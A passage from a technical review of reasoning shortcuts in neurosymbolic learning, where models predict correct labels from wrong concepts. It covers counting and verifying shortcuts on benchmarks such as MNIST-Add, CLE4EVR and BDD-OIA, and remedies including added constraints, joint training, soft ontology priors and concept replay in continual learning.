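Here |*B*| is the number of possible concept combinations, κ is a lower bound on how often each one occurs, and ε is the acceptable concept error. For MNIST-Add with 100 equally common pairs and an error of 1%, this comes to about 921 examples. The figure is low because the restriction already assumes the network can sort the images into the right groups.

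XOR does not meet the condition, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves every label unchanged. He and Li also list modular addition, where the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by *k*. With the digits 0 to 9 and *k* = 10, a model can read every digit as the one five places further on, wrapping from 9 to 0, and still get every label right. For example, it reads a 2 and a 4 as a 7 and a 9, which add up to 16, and the remainder is still 6. The two errors add ten to the sum, which does not change the remainder. With *k* = 11 no such shift exists, so a small change in a rule can decide whether the concepts are ambiguous.

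When there are several solutions, He and Li count the groups whose names differ between them. If there are *d* such groups out of *L*, the concept error averaged over the solutions is at most *d*/*L*. For XOR, both names differ between the two solutions, so the bound is 1. A task whose rules fixed all ten digits except 8 and 9, which a model could swap, would also have two solutions, but its bound would be only 0.2. He and Li report that the concept error depends more closely on this disagreement between solutions than on the number of solutions.

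### Why ruling out swaps is not enough

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, also treat reasoning shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem. For most of their results they add the requirement that no two groups share a name. In their main example, four groups *n*₀, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ contain images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Writing φ for the name of a group, the rules are

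$$\varphi(n_0) + \varphi(n_3) = 3 \qquad\qquad \varphi(n_1) + \varphi(n_2) = 3$$

The group *n*₀ can have any of the four names, which then determines the name of *n*₃. The two remaining names also add up to 3, so *n*₁ and *n*₂ can have them in either order. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 valid mappings. In the order *n*₀, *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, they are 0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210. Only 0123 is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. A model that ended up with one of the eight at random would get three of the four names wrong on average.

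One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two values and check whether the rules still hold. Here, swapping 1 and 2 turns 0123 into 0213, which is also valid. Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules *discriminative* if no swap of two values turns one valid mapping into another.

A task without shortcuts must have this property. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, a swap produces a different mapping, which must therefore break a rule. But the property does not guarantee that there are no shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues show this with three groups, the names 0, 1 and 2, and two rules:

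$$\varphi(n_1) \equiv \varphi(n_0) + 1 \pmod 3 \qquad\qquad \varphi(n_2) \equiv \varphi(n_1) + 1 \pmod 3$$

The names have to count upwards, with 0 following 2, so 012, 120 and 201 are all valid. Swapping any two names makes them count downwards, which breaks the rules. For example, 012 becomes 102, where 0 does not follow 1. A check of every possible swap would therefore miss the two shortcuts, because each changes all three names.

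Shortcuts can remain even when the rules connect every group, as they do for the three groups in the counting example. In the example with eight solutions, no rule connects *n*₀ and *n*₃ with *n*₁ and *n*₂, which leaves each pair some freedom.

Conversely, only the intended mapping is valid in MNIST-Half if names cannot repeat, even though nothing connects 0 and 1 with the other digits. This version of MNIST-Add has the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the names 0 and 1. Since 1 is taken, the 2s and 3s must have the names 2 and 3 in some order to make 5. If the 2s had the name 3, the 4s would also need the name 3 to make 6, which would repeat a name.

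If names can repeat, two more mappings become valid: 01323 and 01412. In the first, the model reads both 2s and 4s as 3s. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general properties of a set of rules guarantee a single solution.

### Symmetry between concepts of different types

Shortcuts often come from a symmetry in the rules, meaning a renaming that still satisfies them. Takemura and colleagues describe these symmetries as the permutations of the values that keep every valid mapping valid. In the counting example, they are the rotations that add 0, 1 or 2 to every name. These rotations connect all three solutions, so the shortcuts are in effect the same error under different names.

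This definition applies the same permutation to every concept. Xu objects that this makes sense only if all concepts have the same possible values. The CLE4EVR benchmark contains images of simple three-dimensional objects. By default, the objects come in two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, and the rule tests whether two objects have the same colour, shape and material.

Applying one permutation to both colours and shapes requires first numbering each attribute's values and padding the shorter lists to the same length. Xu tried this on the 12 combinations of colour, shape and material for which the objects match. Only one shared permutation worked, apart from the one that changes nothing. It swapped red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star at the same time, and left the third shape, a toroid, unchanged. For 60 of the 66 pairs of matching combinations (90.91%),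 no symmetry turned one into the other.

The numbering had removed most of the symmetry. When Xu listed the shapes in a different order, a different shape stayed unchanged, although the rule was the same. A separate permutation for each attribute gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 symmetries, which connect all 12 combinations, so the share of pairs without a symmetry falls from 90.91% to 0%.

Separate permutations do not always account for all the ambiguity. In Kandinsky, another benchmark, the rule is that two of three objects have the same shape and colour and the third differs from them. There are 162 concept vectors that satisfy this rule, and about 82% of the pairs they form have no symmetry between them. Renaming colours and shapes cannot turn a scene in which objects 1 and 2 match into one in which objects 1 and 3 match.

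For yes-or-no concepts, Xu found an exact condition. The only way to relabel such a concept is to flip it, so a relabelling of the whole vector is a choice of which positions to flip. Let Φ be the set of concept vectors that entail a given label, and let *A* be the set of flips that turn every vector in Φ into a vector in Φ. *A* always includes the choice to flip nothing. The flips in *A* connect all the vectors in Φ if and only if Φ is an *affine coset* of *A*, which means that for any vector *c* in Φ,

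$$\Phi = \{\,c \oplus a : a \in A\,\}$$

where ⊕ applies the flips in *a* to the vector *c*. Different choices of flips always turn *c* into different vectors, so *c* can reach exactly as many vectors as there are choices in *A*. The condition therefore holds exactly when Φ and *A* have the same size.

XOR satisfies this condition. Its label 0 fits 00 and 11, and the allowed choices are to flip neither bit or both, so both sets have two members. Under "or", the label 1 fits 01, 10 and 11, so Φ has three members. Any flip would turn one of these into 00, whose label is 0, so the only allowed choice is to flip neither bit. *A* therefore has one member, and none of the ambiguity comes from flips.

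This condition establishes that the solution is unique up to symmetry, so the remaining alternatives are relabelled versions of each other. It is not a test for shortcuts, because XOR satisfies it and still has the shortcut that flips both bits.

A label that fails the condition can still have another kind of symmetry. The "or" rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so exchanging the two concepts would turn 01 into 10. Xu's relabellings don't include this exchange because they only change values within each concept. In the BDD-OIA rules, flipping the idle concept "follow" is the only flip that works for every label, and it accounts for less than 0.35% of the pairs for any combination of actions. That share doesn't include the confusion of pedestrians with red lights.

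### Counting and certifying by computer

Most realistic sets of rules are too large to check for shortcuts by hand, and checking them by computer can also be hard. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, because checking one alternative mapping against the rules is quick, but proving that none exists may require ruling out every alternative.

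The proof turns any logical formula into a set of rules whose unintended mappings correspond to the ways of making the formula true. The task then has no shortcuts exactly when the formula can never be true, and deciding this is a standard hard problem. Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, so it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true. Many sets of rules are easy, but a method that was fast on every set would prove that P = NP.

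In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a suite of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. Its countrss tool estimates the number of shortcuts before any training. According to Takemura and colleagues, rsbench's method goes through all possible true concept vectors and encodes the problem as Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which means determining whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a formula true.

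For the "or" rule with an unrestricted extractor, such a formula could have 16 variables, one for each pair of a true vector and a learned vector. It would require every true vector to map to exactly one learned vector with the same label. The formula is true for 27 settings of the variables, one for each remapping that preserves the labels, and subtracting the identity leaves the 26 shortcuts. Counting the settings that make a formula true is called *model counting*. When there are too many to list, a standard way to estimate the number is to add random conditions that each exclude about half of the settings, count those that remain and scale the result back up.

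Marconato and colleagues note that model counting, unlike the simple product formula, still works when the architecture limits the possible remappings. The main obstacle is the number of concept vectors. MNIST-Half has a manageable 5⁵ = 3,125 in the encoding that Takemura and colleagues consider, but Kandinsky has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million vectors.

Takemura and colleagues built a verifier that avoids this list by searching for alternative mappings directly. It uses *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which the user states the conditions and a solver finds every combination of values that satisfies them. The verifier works in four steps:

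1. It sets up all possible mappings from groups to names, with or without the requirement that names cannot repeat.
2. It checks that the intended mapping obeys every rule, and reports an error if it doesn't.
3. It adds a condition that excludes the intended mapping.
4. It searches for any other mapping that obeys the rules.

Any mapping the search finds is a shortcut, and if the search ends without finding one, none exist, because the solver has covered every possibility. Certifying that a task has no shortcuts therefore doesn't require counting them. The certification also remains valid if the developer later adds correct rules or training examples, since these can only exclude mappings.

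Takemura and colleagues ran the verifier on eight rsbench tasks and stopped each search at 10,000 mappings. The verifier took less than 0.6 seconds per task on average.

| Task | Groups | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if names cannot repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
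| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The rules for each of the last four tasks came from only two to eight invented examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. The only shortcut in MNIST-XOR flips both bits.

A count of zero shortcuts covers only the mappings that the verifier searched. MNIST-Half has no shortcuts if each digit must get a different name, but a real network can give two digits the same name unless something prevents it. The search that allows repeated names is therefore the safer test. Both searches also cover only networks that always give the same name to the same kind of image. An extractor that reads the whole input at once can have other shortcuts, as with XOR, where the number of shortcuts rises from one to 15.

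The figures for tasks with several types of concept also depend on how Takemura and colleagues converted the concepts into a single list of names. Xu points out that the count of 5,759 shortcuts for CLE4EVR is based on a list of eight values, but the benchmark has ten values across four attributes, and the public configuration does not show how these became the list of eight.

A different translation of the full BDD-OIA rules or a larger training set would not eliminate reasoning shortcuts. The concept "follow" never affects any of the four actions, so an extractor that always reports the opposite value for it fits every possible training label.

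## Can the rules be changed so that only the intended concepts fit?

Different rules could make the label depend on a concept that currently doesn't affect it, such as "follow". A developer can either add constraints on the concepts or train the same extractor on additional tasks that use the concepts differently.

### Adding a constraint

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the driving task with three concepts that a red light and a green light never appear together. In a frame labelled "stop" that shows a green light and a pedestrian, the extractor that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would report both a green and a red light, which the new rule forbids. When the light is green, the only concept vector that still entails "stop" is the one with a pedestrian and no red light.

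This works only if the training data contains frames with a green light and a pedestrian together. The extractor must also detect the green light, and the rule for stopping doesn't require this. If it misses the green light in those frames, it can output only a red light, which satisfies the new rule and gives the right label.

The constraint allows six of the eight concept vectors, and four of those six entail "stop". If all six occur in training, the counting formula gives an unrestricted extractor 6⁴ × 2² − 1 = 5,183 shortcuts without the constraint and 4⁴ × 2² − 1 = 1,023 with it. (The earlier figure of 186,623 also counted frames with both lights.) If the extractor always reads the green light correctly, 26 shortcuts remain under the constraint. All of them affect frames without a green light, where the constraint has no effect. An extractor that also detects pedestrians the same way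 in every frame would have to report them correctly in those frames, as it does when the light is green.

The constraint needs no extra labels, but someone has to know a fact that distinguishes the confused concepts. Marconato and colleagues (2023) point out that experts may not be available, and that sometimes no constraint can exclude the wrong concepts without also excluding the intended ones.

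In MNIST-Add, the rule cannot be tightened to exclude this kind of misreading without also excluding valid inputs. Any two digits can occur together, and the rule already gives their sum. To stop a model from reading a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, a developer would have to forbid 3 + 6 = 9, and the model could then no longer add a real 3 and a real 6.

### Training on several tasks

A developer who cannot change a rule can add a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose each frame has one label for what an ordinary car should do and another for what the ambulance should do in an emergency. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights now gets the ambulance's label wrong. If we ignore the green light, the second label reduces the number of shortcuts for an unrestricted extractor from 26 to three. The remaining three always report the pedestrian correctly but misreport the red light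 in frames that also show a pedestrian.

Training on several tasks at once has the same optimal solutions as training on one task with all the rules combined. With *T* tasks, training maximises the sum of their log-probabilities for each input:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x; K_t)$$

No term can be greater than zero, and the intended concepts bring every term to zero. Any other optimal solution must therefore do the same. For a deterministic remapping α, this means that α(*g*) must give the right label in every task:

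$$\bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \; \beta_t^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta_t^*(g)$$

Training on *T* tasks jointly imposes the same condition as training on a single task whose label lists all *T* labels and whose knowledge base is the conjunction of all *T* knowledge bases. Marconato and colleagues proved this for tasks that share the same distribution of true concepts. Joint training therefore never has more shortcuts than the task with the fewest.

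The equivalence holds only at the optimum. Before training reaches it, the two losses can differ because joint training multiplies the labels' separate probabilities, while the combined task uses the probability that all the labels are correct at once.

A second task helps only if it has different answers for concept vectors that have the same answer in the first. The overview uses the toy training set for addition as an example, which contains two pairs of digits, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. Suppose the model must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. It can no longer read the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, because 1 is not greater than 4. But both tasks still allow it to read the 3 as a 4, the 2 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6.

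The product is more informative. Two numbers with the sum *s* and the product *p* are the solutions of *t*² − *st* + *p* = 0, so the two labels together determine both digits except for their order. The overview states that only the intended reading survives, but with these two examples a model can still swap 4 with 5 or 3 with 2, because neither operation depends on the order. A third example, a 5 and a 2, removes these swaps. With the comparison instead of the product, two shortcuts remain even after that example. If the same network reads each digit, the numbers of shortcuts are as follows:

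| Labels | Two training pairs | Three training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 59 | 5 |
| Sum and comparison | 14 | 2 |
| Sum and product | 3 | 0 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is still useful for an extractor that reads both images at once. Even if all 100 digit pairs occur in training, such an extractor can reverse any pair of different digits without changing the sum or the product, which leaves about 10²⁷ shortcuts. With the comparison as a third label, every digit pair has a unique combination of labels, so no shortcuts remain for any architecture.

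The main experiment on joint training is MNIST-AddMul, from the 2023 paper. The training data contained only three digit pairs, and models learned to predict the sum, the product or both. All of them read each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues measured how well the models recognised the digits with the F1 score, which penalises both false reports and missed cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages over ten runs were:

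| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multiplication | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The clearest shortcut appeared on addition, where the model trained with the semantic loss scored 99.5 on the sums but 0.0 on the digits. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored zero on the digits, but they scored only 68.1 and 67.4 on the sums, so their zeros partly reflect training that never reached the optimum. On multiplication, the semantic-loss model and Logic Tensor Networks did fairly well overall but never recognised one particular digit.

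These results are from 2023 and cover very little data. The August 2026 overview still lists joint training as tested only on variants of MNIST-Add, and it lists no tests of editing the knowledge base.

Joint training requires labels for every task. In MNIST-AddMul, this saves little work over labeling the digits directly, because anyone who can supply both the sum and the product of two images already knows the digits. Joint training is more attractive when the second label comes from existing records, such as a log of what ambulance drivers did. More labels do not always help, though. BDD-OIA has labels for four driving actions, each effectively a separate task, and its concepts are still highly ambiguous.

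### Repairing the rules step by step

Takemura and colleagues automated the search for missing constraints. Their greedy repair algorithm runs their verifier to find a shortcut. It then picks a group of images that the shortcut maps to the wrong concept, adds a constraint that requires the intended concept for that group, and runs the verifier again.

In the example with the digits 0 to 3 and eight valid mappings, the verifier might first find 0213, which swaps 1 and 2. The algorithm then adds the constraint φ(*n*₁) = 1. Since the names of *n*₁ and *n*₂ must add up to 3, this also fixes *n*₂, and only 0123 and 3120 remain. Adding φ(*n*₀) = 0 leaves only the intended mapping. The example with three rotated mappings needs just one constraint, because fixing any name determines the other two.

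Each round removes at least the shortcut the verifier found and keeps the intended mapping, so a task with *k* shortcuts needs at most *k* rounds. This bound isn't very useful when *k* is in the thousands. But each round also fixes a different group, so the number of rounds that add a constraint can't exceed the number of groups.

The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest repair. Takemura and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard when the constraints come from a given list and each may fix several names at once. If a task starts with no rules, the chosen constraints must together fix every group. Choosing as few as possible is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

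The algorithm ran on the same eight rsbench tasks as the verifier, with repeated names allowed. MNIST-XOR, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math each needed one constraint, and MNIST-EvenOdd needed two. The reduced Kandinsky task needed eight and BDD-OIA needed 21, which in both cases meant fixing every group. The algorithm did not repair CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA within 100 rounds, although a random variant repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs.

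Takemura and colleagues describe the failure on SDD-OIA as consistent with the NP-hardness result, but that result is about finding the smallest repair, and any repair would have counted as a success here. SDD-OIA has 21 groups, and fixing all of them would leave only the intended mapping, so the algorithm as described should have finished after adding at most 21 constraints.

A constraint such as φ(*n*₁) = 1 is a concept label written as a rule, because someone has to establish that the images in that group show a 1. The algorithm is therefore most useful for choosing which concepts to label. For BDD-OIA, it selected all of them, so it did not reduce the amount of labeling.

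### Constraints that can be broken

A hard constraint can do damage if it is sometimes false. At a junction with a red light for one lane and a green light for another, the exclusion rule would forbid the correct concepts. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, proposed constraints that make a concept vector less likely without ruling it out. They take these from an *ontology*, a set of formal statements, or axioms, about how concepts relate. Each concept vector gets a weight:

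$$w(c) = \mathbb{1}\{c \models H\}\,\exp\Big(-\gamma \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big)$$

*H* contains the axioms that must hold. For each of the others, *v*ⱼ(*c*) measures from 0 to 1 how badly *c* violates the axiom, λⱼ is the axiom's weight, and γ sets the strength of all the soft axioms together. The probability of a label becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{c\,:\,\beta^*(c)=y} p(c \mid x)\,w(c)}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,w(c)}$$

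Suppose a frame labelled "stop" certainly shows a green light, and the extractor gives a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each. Three readings entail "stop": a red light, a pedestrian, or both. Without axioms, these readings are equally likely, so a red light and a pedestrian each have a probability of 0.67 given the label. A soft exclusion rule between red and green lights, with γλ = 1, multiplies the weight of the two readings with a red light by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. This raises the probability of a pedestrian to 0.79 and lowers that of a red light to 0.42, so training favours the correct concept.

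This influence disappears when the extractor puts all its probability on one vector that entails the label, because the numerator and denominator then contain the same single term and the weight cancels out. Soft axioms therefore don't change the number of deterministic shortcuts and can only steer training away from some of them.

Song and Hoehndorf tested the method on four benchmarks, with ten runs each. On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, the method's concept F1 was 36.2 out of 100. It was 33.2 with γ set to zero, 33.0 for a model that treated the same axioms as hard constraints, and 45.6 with full concept labels. Accuracy on the driving decision was about 77% in every case.

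The largest gain was on MNIST-Add, where the concept F1 rose from 22.2 without axioms to 49.8 with them. Nearly all of this gain came from one axiom, that the smaller digit usually comes first; without it, the score was 26.0. The axiom was informative because the experimenters had sorted every pair that way. It describes the data and leaves the rule of addition unchanged, but a developer could not rely on it for ordinary pairs of digits. The models without axioms also got about 99% of the sums right while misreading most digits, which they could hardly have done if one network had read each digit separately.

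The axioms helped more when the model also used them after training. F1 rose to 91.5 when the model chose the most probable digits given its predicted sum and the axioms. Much of the correction came from this reasoning step, so an engineer who reused only the extractor would lose that part. Adding concept labels during training raised the extractor's own score to 89.5, even without the ordering axiom.

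On a logic task with three handwritten bits, a fifth of the training examples broke the benchmark's constraint. The model that enforced the constraint strictly had a concept F1 of 52.0, compared with 78.0 for the soft version and 77.6 for a similar model without it. The soft constraint therefore did no harm but brought no clear benefit. Soft axioms can still mislead a model if they favour a shortcut. When Song and Hoehndorf added such an axiom on MNIST-Add, the chosen digits moved towards the shortcut as the axiom's weight increased.

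The method needs no concept labels for training, but checking the axioms may require some. For BDD-OIA, Song and Hoehndorf accepted an expert's axiom only if fewer than 5% of the real concept annotations violated it. For the full set of 21 concepts, they found no axiom that the annotations supported, so they used none.

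## How does the training data create or remove shortcuts?

A rule excludes a misreading only if the misreading breaks the rule on some training example. This is why the ban on simultaneous red and green lights needed frames with both a green light and a pedestrian. In the counting formula, each distinct combination in the training data adds one equation that a remapping must satisfy, however often the combination occurs. A large data set can therefore leave as many shortcuts as a small one if both contain the same combinations.

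### Four digits and four sums

Take the toy version of MNIST-Add again, with the two training examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and let the same network read every digit. Write *h*(4) for the digit that the network outputs when it sees a 4. The labels require

$$h(4) + h(5) = 9 \qquad\qquad h(3) + h(2) = 5$$

The network can map the 4 to any of the ten digits, and *h*(5) must then be 9 minus that digit. It can map the 3 to any digit from 0 to 5, and *h*(2) must then be 5 minus that digit. This gives 10 × 6 = 60 possible mappings, of which 59 are shortcuts.

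In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues add two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which leave only the intended reading of these four digits. The first gives 2*h*(5) = 10, so the network must read a 5 as 5. It must then read the 4 as 4 to make 9, the 3 as 3 to make 8, and the 2 as 2 to make 5.

Adding either new example alone would leave five shortcuts. With only 5 + 5, the network reads the 4 and the 5 correctly but can still confuse the 3 and the 2. With only 5 + 3, it can misread all four digits together, for example by reading the 5 as a 6, the 4 as a 3, the 3 as a 2 and the 2 as a 3. Even with both examples, the network can read the six digits that never occur in training as anything.

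### Which pairs determine the digits

The same reasoning works for any set of sums. Draw a point for each digit, and join two digits with a line, or *edge*, if they appear together in a training example. Let *e*ᵢ = *h*(*i*) − *i* be the error in reading the digit *i*. If *i* and *j* appear together, their predicted sum must equal their true sum, so

$$e_i + e_j = 0$$

Two digits joined by an edge therefore have errors of the same size and opposite sign, so in a connected group of digits, one error determines all the others.

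Suppose first that the group contains no cycle with an odd number of edges. Its digits then fall into two sets, *A* and *B*, and every edge runs between the sets. The network can add any number *t* to every digit in *A* and subtract it from every digit in *B*, as long as the results stay between 0 and 9. The number of possible readings is

$$1 + \min(9 - \max A,\ \min B) + \min(\min A,\ 9 - \max B)$$

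The second term is how far *t* can go up, and the third is how far it can go down. For *A* = {4} and *B* = {5}, the sum is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, and for *A* = {3} and *B* = {2}, it is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, as before.

An odd cycle removes this freedom. The path returns to its starting digit after an odd number of sign changes, so the error there equals its own negative and must be zero. The network then has to read every digit in the group correctly. A digit paired with itself is the shortest odd cycle, which is why 5 + 5 was useful. The sums 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3 also form an odd cycle.

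The limits of the digit range sometimes have the same effect. If *A* contains both 0 and 9, the network cannot shift *A* up without pushing 9 out of range, or down without pushing 0 out.

This test is complete for sums of two digits when one network reads each digit separately. If the digits form separate groups, the numbers of possible readings multiply. Two groups with six readings each give 6 × 6 = 36 combined readings, of which one is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts.

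The number of combinations in the training data can be a poor guide to how much ambiguity remains. If the data pairs every even digit with every odd digit (25 combinations, ignoring order), the network can still swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9, because the even digit goes up by one and the odd digit goes down by one, leaving the sum unchanged. If the data instead contains only the nine combinations of 5 with each other digit, no shortcuts remain. The other digits would all have to shift by the same amount, which would push either 0 or 9 out of range.

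### When the data is already complete

For some rules, no choice of digit combinations in the training data removes the shortcuts. Suppose the label records only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The errors of two digits that appear together must then add up to an even number instead of zero. Pairing a digit with itself requires 2*e* to be even, which is true of every whole number *e*, so odd cycles don't help.

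The network can either read every digit as some digit of the same parity or read every digit as some digit of the opposite parity. All 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 of these readings give the right label for all 100 digit pairs, and there are no other pairs that could rule any of them out. Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that shortcuts also occur in practice when the data is complete.

Collecting more images that show combinations of concepts already in the data helps the network handle unfamiliar handwriting or weather, but it doesn't change the number of shortcuts. Adding new combinations can reduce that number. Once the data includes every combination, only new kinds of labels help, such as labels for the concepts themselves or the answer to a second question about the same image.

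Data collection can also create shortcuts by leaving out combinations of concepts, which is a form of *selection bias*. Suppose a company records its driving data only on roads closed to pedestrians. If we ignore the green light, some frames have a red light and some don't, but none have a pedestrian. An unrestricted extractor now has 47 shortcuts, compared with 26 when all four combinations of red light and pedestrian occur.

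The additional shortcuts are also more dangerous. With complete data, every shortcut makes the car stop when it should, but with the biased data, 21 of the 47 give the wrong label for at least one of the missing combinations. For example, the extractor might detect nothing when a pedestrian is present, so the car would drive on, and no test on data from the same roads would reveal this.

### Tasks that arrive one after another

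Missing combinations are a particular problem in *continual learning*, where a model trains on a sequence of tasks and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones (*catastrophic forgetting*). A common remedy is *replay*, in which the model keeps training on the stored examples. Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested whether rules and replay together are enough.

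Their first benchmark, MNAdd-Seq, divides MNIST-Add into nine tasks with two sums each, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17. It has no shortcuts because every task includes a digit paired with itself, and the other pairs connect all the task's digits to it. DeepProbLog was trained without concept labels but with DER, a replay method that stores the old model's outputs along with the examples. After the last task, it got 68.3% of the sums and 81.3% of the digits right. Without replay, both figures were about 7%. A concept bottleneck model with DER, which had concept labels for 10% of its data but had to learn addition itself, got only 18.6% of the sums right. Building the rules into a model therefore helps it retain earlier tasks when the data leaves no ambiguity.

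The second benchmark, MNAdd-Shortcut, has two tasks. The first contains only the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second contains all sums of two odd digits. The even digits form the chain 0–6–4–8–2, which has no odd cycle and allows five shortcuts. One of them adds five to 0, 2 and 4 and subtracts five from 6 and 8. DeepProbLog often learned this shortcut, probably because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9. The cause was the lack of any example connecting the even digits to the odd ones, not the order of the tasks, since DeepProbLog also often learned the shortcut when it trained on both tasks at once. One more sum, such as 0 + 1 = 1, would have removed all five shortcuts.

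The third benchmark is the original version of CLE4EVR, in which the model decides whether two objects have the same shape, the same colour, both or neither. There are ten shapes and ten colours, but each of the five tasks uses two of each that appear in no other task. A model would need to compare all 45 pairs of shapes to learn that all ten differ, and the tasks contain only five of those pairs. For shapes alone, this leaves 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, ways to assign names without making an error. Even comparing all 45 pairs would leave 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, because a rule about sameness doesn't determine which shape has which name.

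Marconato and colleagues proposed a method called COOL, which replays concepts as well as labels. For each stored example, it also stores the concept probabilities $\tilde q$ that the earlier model produced. While the model learns the next task, COOL adds a penalty averaged over a batch *M* of stored examples:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,\tilde q,y)\in M}\Big[\lambda_C\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C\mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\big) - \lambda_Y \log p_\theta(y\mid x;K)\Big]$$

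The first term measures how far the new concept probabilities have moved from the old ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second term is ordinary replay of the labels, and the two λs are weights. The study also proves a bound that motivates the first term. The new model does well on the earlier tasks if the old model did well on them and the new model does well on the current task while keeping its concept probabilities close to the old ones.

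Stable concepts are useful only if they are correct, so COOL also needs a few concept labels. The table compares COOL with DER after the last task. The final column gives label accuracy on combinations that never occurred in training, such as an even digit with an odd one. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Examples with concept labels | Method | Labels | Concepts | Labels, new combinations |
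|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | none | DER | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | none | COOL | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | DER | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| CLE4EVR | none | DER | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| CLE4EVR | none | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| CLE4EVR | 1% | DER | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| CLE4EVR | 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

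Without concept labels, COOL was no better than DER, because it preserved the wrong concepts. With 1% of the concept labels, it was far more accurate than DER on concepts and on new combinations. On MNAdd-Shortcut, DER was still more accurate on familiar sums, so a developer who compared only those sums would have picked the model with the lower concept accuracy. DER's concept accuracy of 49.3% is about what a network would score if it read the odd digits correctly and the even digits wrongly.

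### Rare combinations and rare concepts

The counting formula assumes unlimited data, in which every combination in the support eventually appears, but a finite sample may miss a rare one. If each combination has a probability of at least κ, the chance that a particular one is missing from *N* examples is at most (1 − κ)ᴺ, which is less than *e*^(−κ*N*). With |*B*| combinations, the chance that any of them is missing is less than |*B*|*e*^(−κ*N*), and He and Li's sample-size bound makes *N* large enough to keep this below the acceptable error. For 100 digit pairs and an error of 1%, the bound requires about 921 examples if all pairs are equally common, and about 9,210 if the rarest pair has a probability of one in a thousand.

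Even when all concepts are equally common in the training data, the rule can make some harder to learn than others. *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) shows this with a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. The task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately, because a pair of equal digits has that digit as its label. If all digits are equally common and the network reads every 0 as a 1, the predicted label is wrong only when both digits are 0, which happens in 1% of examples. If the network reads every 9 as an 8 instead, the predicted label is wrong in 19%. Training therefore penalizes misread zeros much less, and in the experiment 0 was the hardest digit to learn.

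Balancing the labels reverses the order of difficulty. A tenth of the examples must then have the label 0, and both digits in these examples are zeros. Balanced labels therefore require about 32% of all digits to be zeros and only 5% to be nines. Wang and colleagues calculate that 0 then becomes the easiest digit.

To derive such predictions, they fix the model's overall label error and compute the largest error on each digit that is compatible with it. A simpler bound covers the average over all digits. If pairs of equal digits all have different labels, then for *c* concept values

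$$\text{concept error} \le \sqrt{c(c-1)\times \text{label error}}$$

This guarantees correct concepts when the label error is zero, but the guarantee is weak otherwise. With ten digits, guaranteeing at most 10% concept error requires a label error of about 0.01%.

The imbalance gets worse with more digits per example. With five digits, the label is 0 only when all five are 0, which happens once in 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 examples, and about 97% of random training sets of that size would contain no such example. In those sets, reading every 0 as a 1 produces no errors. A task with no shortcuts in theory can therefore have one in the available training data.

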